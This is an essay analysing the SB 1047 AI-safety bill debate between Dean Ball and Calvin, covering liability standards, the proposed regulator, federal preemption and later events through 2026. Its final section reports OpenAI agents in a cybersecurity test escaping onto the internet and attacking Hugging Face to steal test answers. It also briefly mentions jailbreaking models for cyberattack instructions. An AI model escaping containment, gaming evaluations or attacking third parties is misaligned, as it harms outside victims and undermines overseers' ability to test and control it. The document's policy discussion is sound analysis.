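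Ball described how this might happen on The Cognitive Revolution in August. After a cyberattack, investigators often don't know which tools the attacker used. They might learn that GPT-4 had played a part without seeing the attacker's prompts or the model's answers. An ambitious California prosecutor who wanted a big AI case could sue anyway, and a single judge would have to decide what counts as materially enabling a harm and how much evidence is enough. Ball acknowledged that Calvin had worked hard to make the phrase precise, but he still thought one "really stupid opinion" could set the standard for the whole country.

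Calvin answered that these companies already had to take reasonable care, and Brookings likewise wrote that existing tort law held AI developers to this standard. Calvin thought the bill would bring this duty to executives' attention and spell out parts of it, such as cybersecurity, testing, and considering how others might misuse a model. He called the standard's vagueness "a bug and a feature". He also argued that liability costs little if the skeptics are right, because a company whose models never cause a disaster has nothing to pay for.

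Ball replied to the first point that, in practice, it is hard to sue a software company for negligence, even when a bug costs the customer money. Open-source developers also rely on broad waivers of liability. The existing duty rarely leads to a successful lawsuit, whereas the bill would have given the Attorney General explicit power to enforce a duty, so it would have changed more than Calvin implied. Mowshowitz thought the change was smaller, because a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would face enormous lawsuits under existing law.

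The final text mainly required developers to take reasonable care, so the phrase "strict liability" does not fit it. A developer could have defended itself by showing that it had a good plan and followed it. The Attorney General would have had to prove the case, so missing chat logs would often have helped the company. A trial judge's ruling would not have bound other courts, although frightened companies might have treated it as a national rule.

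Ball's fear gets some support from a clause that prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, without mentioning what the developer knew or how carefully it had tested. A court might have read this as a separate duty, which a company could breach even if it had been careful. More importantly, a jury that has just heard about mass casualties may doubt that the company was careful enough. The bill would have created negligence liability with an unpredictable standard, and this is a serious objection, but a weaker one than Ball's phrase implies.

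### The wastewater case under both texts

Suppose that a hacker uses a covered model to write Ball's email, gets into the plant's systems and causes $600 million of damage.

| Step | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer decides whether it can rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. If it can't, it must implement all covered guidance. | The developer writes and publishes a safety plan. It only has to consider outside guidance. |
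| Before release | Without a certificate, the developer needs reasonable safeguards to stop people from using hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. | The developer tests the model and takes reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. |
| Does the attack count? | Only if it would have been significantly harder without a covered model. | Only if the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it, and caused or materially enabled the damage. |
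| Can the state sue? | The Attorney General must sue if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the rules. | The Attorney General may sue, but can win penalties only if a violation caused the damage or created an imminent danger. |
| Who risks prosecution for perjury? | Anyone who signed a certificate knowing that it was false. | Nobody. |

The developer would probably not have been liable under either version of the bill, because the email contributed so little to the attack. The final text made this much clearer. An email asking someone to reset a password is not a set of instructions for a cyberattack, and no reasonable developer would train its model to refuse every request to write one.

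The answer changes if the model finds an unknown flaw in the plant's control software and explains step by step how to exploit it. That could easily count as precise instructions, and the case would then depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Ball pointed out that users could already jailbreak nearly all models into giving precise instructions for a cyberattack, depending on how strictly "precise" was interpreted. His worry about an unpredictable court applies much better to this case than to his own example.

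### Transparency and private certification

After the veto, Ball put more emphasis on making safety practices public. On the Lawfare podcast in October 2024, he argued that published safety plans would help clarify what reasonable care means. If every large developer publishes its plan, a court can compare a careless company with its competitors instead of inventing a standard after a disaster.

That month he also wrote an article for TIME with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was much more worried about advanced AI than Ball. They agreed that frontier companies should tell the public when they discover major new capabilities, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, explain why they believe their models are safe, and protect employees who raise concerns.

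Anthropic warned Newsom in a letter that transparency might not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. Anthropic recommended adding stronger incentives, such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators. The following year, it nevertheless endorsed SB 53, a bill built around disclosure rules, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

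In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that the government authorize and oversee private regulators that would certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, but certified companies would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they have harmed) when customers misused their models.

Under this system, a developer would know in advance what it had to do, and if a customer carried out an attack, a court could not decide afterward that the developer should have done more. But the private bodies would still have to write the standards that Ball said did not exist in 2024. If they set the standards too low, the victims of an attack would lose their claim against the developer, and the developer would have less reason to do more than the certificate required.

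## The new regulator, California's role and the evidence of danger

Ball worried about what a court might do about liability after a disaster, but he was at least as worried about what the Frontier Model Division would do if no disaster came. He made this argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published on Hyperdimensional in early summer 2024, through a story about an employee of the new office. He based the story on SB 1047 but meant it to apply to any agency that regulates AI models. He asked readers to assume that AI would threaten the incomes of politically powerful groups within 10 to 20 years, perhaps sooner, and that those groups would be able to put pressure on regulators.

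### An office with little to do

The new regulator's staff would be hired to prevent catastrophes. If AI-assisted attacks turned out to be common, Ball expected the FBI and other agencies to take over much of that work. If attacks were rare, he thought the staff would spend their days filing companies' safety certificates and would look for something else to do to prove the new office's worth.

Meanwhile, many parents start homeschooling their children with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose students and lay off employees, and California's powerful teachers' unions treat this as an emergency. Ball expected large general models to beat single-task models, so the teaching software would probably run on the same models that the office oversees. Legislators and unions ask the office whether the software is biased, whether it follows the state curriculum,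 and how it responds to a child who asks how to make a bomb. The office has no authority over any of this, but it has the state's experts on frontier models, and it doesn't want to lose its budget.

In Ball's scenario, an official then goes back to the developer's safety certificates and easily finds fault with them, because experts disagree about best practice in AI safety. The office or the Attorney General sends a warning letter, demands internal records and perhaps sues. In the next session, legislators reward the office with more staff and wider powers. The stated concern is catastrophic risk, but the developer is in trouble because its product was taking work away from teachers. Ball invited readers who liked public schools to substitute any other field they hoped AI would transform.

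Labenz had a similar worry about medicine. On Cognitive Revolution in May, he said GPT-4's answers to medical questions had impressed him, and that blocking such advice to protect doctors' jobs would be a very bad mistake. Calvin agreed about the benefits and said the bill took no position on employment.

In the same debate, Ball criticized how the state would pay for the Division. California had a budget deficit of about $60 billion, he said, so the money would come from fees and fines on AI companies. He compared this to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which charges the companies it regulates. Officials whose salaries come from an industry may end up serving it, a problem known as regulatory capture. The arrangement would also keep the Division out of the normal budget process, so legislators would find it hard to shrink the office if people worried less about AI in five years.

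The funding argument is hard to reconcile with the story about schools, in which the staff give in partly because they fear for their budget. Legislators would have had less influence over an office that raised its own money. Regulators can suffer from either problem, but the Division was unlikely to suffer badly from both.

### What the bill's text could not settle

Calvin replied in May that the Division would receive certifications but could not issue licenses or make binding rules, and that the Attorney General would do most of the enforcing. He also had doubts about a centralized AI regulator, because he thought governments lack the technical expertise, but he did not think the bill created one.

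This was a fair description of the Division's formal powers, apart from its power over the computing thresholds. But it doesn't refute Ball's story, in which the office could not approve or reject models either. Ball worried about informal pressure and about powers that the legislature might add later. Late in the debate, Calvin himself observed that Ball seemed to object more to what the bill might become than to its current wording.

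No wording could have settled that, because the argument depends on several predictions. For it to hold, dangerous models would have to be too rare to keep the office busy, general models would have to dominate fields like education, the threatened professions would have to see this particular office as a useful way to fight back, and its officials would have to give in. The lawsuit is the least convincing step, since a judge would want evidence of a threat involving weapons or power grids rather than a dispute over teaching. Still, a demand for internal records can slow a company down without going to court.

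A reader who commented on the post shared all of Ball's concerns but, unlike him, thought modest regulation now might prevent a worse law later. The reader imagined someone modifying an open model to produce shocking racist material, and an interest group exploiting the outrage. An existing agency would make small concessions to look responsive. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law in the middle of the panic, and the reader expected it to be broader and worse.

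Ball was right that professions would seek protection from AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited laws in Nevada and Illinois against chatbots providing mental health services, and called this "ugly interest group politics". But neither state needed a frontier AI regulator to pass its law. Professions with enough influence can go straight to the legislature, so the Division would have given them less extra power than Ball suggested.

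### What changed in August

The August amendments abolished the Division. Calvin's overview explains where its work went:

| Task | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety guidance for developers | The Division | The Government Operations Agency |
| Updating the computing thresholds | The Division | The Government Operations Agency |
| Standards for auditors | Optional guidance from the Division | Binding regulations from the agency |
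| Receiving safety plans and audit reports | The Division | The Attorney General, with redacted copies for the public |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members, with more expertise in weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety |

The board would oversee the agency's work under the bill. Although the state lost an office, the rules for auditors became binding, which gave it a new power.

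Soon after 15 August, Ball wrote in his Hyperdimensional post on the amendments that the Division "still exists in all but name" and that the agency's guidelines would probably become rules in practice. He sounded less worried on 23 August, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that the Division was gone and some of its powers had shrunk. He said his political-economy concerns were "significantly lower" than in his first months of studying the bill.

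The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the post was about which functions had survived, while on the podcast Ball was comparing the bill with its earlier versions. But the post also put the Division first among criticisms that hadn't changed much since February. The podcast is probably the better guide to what he thought, since the amendments had removed a large part of his story. The agency could no longer extend the bill to small companies that adapted open models. Labenz had also changed his position. Earlier that summer he had been inclined to withdraw his tentative support because the regulator seemed too powerful, but now he said he would sign the bill.

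Ball still thought the Government Operations Agency was a poor choice. It mostly provides internal services like IT and human resources to other state agencies, and he doubted it had the right culture to oversee frontier technology. He also worried about "soft law", official guidance that isn't binding but that companies feel they have to follow. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said the commission would look unfavorably on companies that switched from open to closed models. If Meta decided its next model was too dangerous to release openly, it might hesitate to keep it closed for fear of the commission.

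Ball also thought the binding rules for auditors could cause trouble. If the agency required audits to include data on how customers used a model, developers of open models could not pass, because they don't have that data. He admitted that he hadn't thought this through in detail. Calvin said the rules were only meant to make audits fair and thorough, not to tell companies how to develop AI.

Ball could also imagine the agency being too weak. It might publish 36-page memos telling companies to think about risk, and the companies would comply as a formality. Then something terrible would happen because everyone had grown complacent. He didn't know whether this was more likely than the story about schools.

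### Sacramento or Washington

A more capable agency would not have satisfied Ball, because he doubted that California should be regulating AI at all. He thought officials in Brussels and Sacramento had realized they could regulate technology for the whole West. SB 1047 concerned a handful of companies, but it would have applied to them anywhere in the country if they did business in California. Ball predicted that Texas would not put up with this for long, and he suggested that such conflicts could help break up the United States.

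Ball made a more practical argument in his post on the amendments. The bill required the board to include experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which he took as a sign that the whole subject belonged with the federal government. The bill also required developers to show the Attorney General their unredacted safety plans on request. Ball warned that if a company had tested its model for weapons risks with federal agencies, this requirement could force it to hand over classified information, possibly in breach of federal law. But federal law overrides state law where they conflict, so the company could probably have refused. The bill needed a clearer exception for classified information, but that is a much smaller problem than Ball's claim that California should have no role in regulating these risks.

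Ball wanted Congress to settle the matter through preemption, in which a federal law bars states from legislating on a subject. He and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a law that would have barred states from regulating AI models but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism*, discussed the proposal in July. Rozenshtein argued that the federal government was likelier to have the necessary expertise. More importantly, he thought the whole country should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. He didn't mind California setting its own limits on car emissions, because Californians breathe the smog, but he saw nothing especially Californian about a bioweapon. He did not think the bill was unconstitutional. If Congress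 took over the subject and then passed no safety law, he was prepared to accept that as the national consensus. (He had not yet decided whether he agreed with Ball's argument about regulators and interest groups.)

Rubenstein, who teaches constitutional law at Washburn University, answered that preemption is itself a political question. Every state has two senators, who may not want to give up their state's powers, and Congress had already spent perhaps a decade arguing about data privacy.

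Kevin Frazier, the host, asked why California shouldn't do the country a favor by preventing disasters that nearly every American would want to prevent. Ball agreed that California would in effect be legislating for all Americans. But he said Congress had lost much of its enthusiasm for such rules since 2023, and he doubted that voters would support them if they delayed cancer cures by 20 years, though he gave no evidence that SB 1047 would cause such a delay.

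Calvin replied in the August debate that Congress could override California's law whenever it wanted. He had worked in the US Senate for a year and did not expect it to keep up with a technology that was improving exponentially. He said federal agencies couldn't fill the gap either, because courts were limiting what they could do without explicit permission from Congress. This is a good reply to the complaint that California was taking a decision away from the nation. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about California's reach, since companies would follow the state's rules until Congress acted and might by then have organized their work around them.

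### How much evidence should come first

Labenz asked Ball in August whether he would accept the risks of a misguided agency if he were more confident that very powerful AI was coming by 2027. Ball said this was "the fundamental question" for him. He said governments had a lot of work to do if AI was going to make huge leaps every 18 to 24 months, but he was undecided about whether it would.

Ball and Calvin had already argued about timing in May. Ball wanted researchers to study AI first, develop standards from what they learned, and only then write laws, which he thought might take five years. Calvin said he would love to have five years but feared biological attacks and attacks on infrastructure within that time. Ball replied that nobody had made a compelling case for such dangers, and that he mostly saw charts and appeals to authority. He added that people had also worried about GPT-2,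 GPT-3 and GPT-4. Calvin thought they had been right to keep an open mind, and noted that the companies had tested those models before releasing them.

In his August post, Ball wrote that public policy "should react to known facts". He acknowledged that AI might become so dangerous that it would be wildly irresponsible to release models without government-mandated testing. In that case, he wrote, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". On the podcast he added that a simplified federal version could probably be enough for a few years.

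Calvin thought people could support the bill without sharing his forecasts. He compared the situation to the discovery of a new virus that might or might not cause a pandemic. Shutting down society would do far too much harm, but starting work on a vaccine would make sense. Similarly, he thought requiring companies to test their models and be open about their precautions would be worthwhile under most forecasts, because little would be lost if the dangers never appeared.

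He also warned that waiting could lead to much harsher rules. If a model suddenly frightened the government, he expected something like the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few national security officials would decide everything in secret, without the public argument that had improved SB 1047. Ball agreed that this was "a major risk" of his approach and called it the main trade-off.

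But Ball didn't believe that Congress would stand by for three years while models did terrifying things. Newman had less faith in Congress, because after the coronavirus pandemic he had watched the government neglect nasal vaccines and better monitoring for new diseases, although these would cost far less than another pandemic. Ball drew almost the opposite lesson from the pandemic, because he had seen the government transform the economy within days. Calvin accepted that governments can do a great deal in an emergency but doubted that they do it wisely.

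One difficulty with waiting for known facts is that AI companies hold most of them. If nobody has to test models for dangerous abilities and report the results, the public may learn the facts only from an accident. Ball's own standard therefore gives some support to the bill's testing and disclosure rules, but less to its liability rules, which would have imposed costs before anyone knew how large the danger was. In the debate, Newman similarly called for policies that would make more information public.

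### Ball's later judgments

The veto reassured Ball only briefly. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute's summary of his reaction, he feared that California would turn to heavy regulation of how people use AI, with impact assessments for every "high stakes" use, a phrase that in his experience covers practically everything valuable. He had generally preferred to regulate uses, but he now saw how extensive such regulation could become. During the August debate, he had already called some of California's other AI bills worse than SB 1047.

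In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said he was "starkly opposed" to the first version of SB 1047 but only "moderately opposed" by the end, when he thought there was a plausible case for it. He still disliked the computing threshold and thought the liability rules were premature. About a month after the August amendments, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. After using it a little, Ball concluded that superhuman mathematical reasoning was in sight and predicted that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without any new architecture.

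This rapid progress was one reason Ball supported SB 53 in 2025. He also said that he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. Shortly before the legislature passed SB 53, he told Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign it that month, which Newsom did. Ball doubted the bill would calm the average American's fears about AI, but he said it could still be worth doing.

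His general approach had changed less. He told 80,000 Hours that democratic governments are meant to be reactive, with exceptions for well-defined threats such as quantum computers, which experts have strong mathematical reasons to expect will break today's encryption. He argued that AI was harder to plan for because nobody knew what form it would take. A model that keeps learning after its release might need quite different rules from one that has a very long memory. Even if he were 60 or 70 percent confident in a forecast, he would not want to base a law for everyone on it.

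He also still thought interest groups might take over a central AI regulator. But he now valued preemption mainly as a defense against laws that protect particular occupations, and much less as a way to stop bills like SB 53.

By June 2026, Ball was criticizing the federal government for much the same kind of secrecy that Calvin had warned about. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he objected to a new executive order under which intelligence agencies would test frontier models before release, in a voluntary program with mostly classified details. He said about 20 people were improvising a system for governing AI, and 15 of them didn't know much about it. The government had also imposed worldwide export controls on frontier models with 90 minutes' notice. Ball wanted Congress and the public involved. He now spoke well of the states, welcoming the similar transparency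 rules in California, New York and Illinois.

These developments support Calvin's prediction, but they don't show that SB 1047 would have prevented them. A California law might have given federal officials a public process to build on, but officials might also have ignored it.

Ball said in the same interview that he had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026, and that they had arrived roughly on time. They arrived less than two years after he told Calvin that developing proper standards might take five years. Calvin doubted that there was that much time, and he was right about cyberattacks, at least.

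Ball now works for OpenAI, one of the companies these laws regulate, but he publicly supported SB 53 before he took the job.

### The incidents of 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet. According to Mission Local, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, essentially to steal the answers to the test. A state official told California legislators in August that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report.

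Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. Calvin said that the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such a loss of control. The audits would have begun only in 2026, perhaps too late to make a difference in this case. But the public might have learned more from them afterwards. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate only 18 days of events, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor required by law would have depended less on the company's permission.

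Other incidents involved deliberate misuse or targets outside the industry. In October, a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a breach of an Australian government health portal in June and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to European regulators.

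Ball had asked for known facts, and these are facts about what AI agents can already do. They make it hard to dismiss the bill's concern with cyberattacks as speculation. They provide much less evidence about biological weapons, and they don't prove that safety plans or the threat of lawsuits would have stopped the attacks.

Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 that the dangers SB 1047 was meant to prevent were "hypothetical". Two of them, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, told Mission Local in September 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI, but Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive law.
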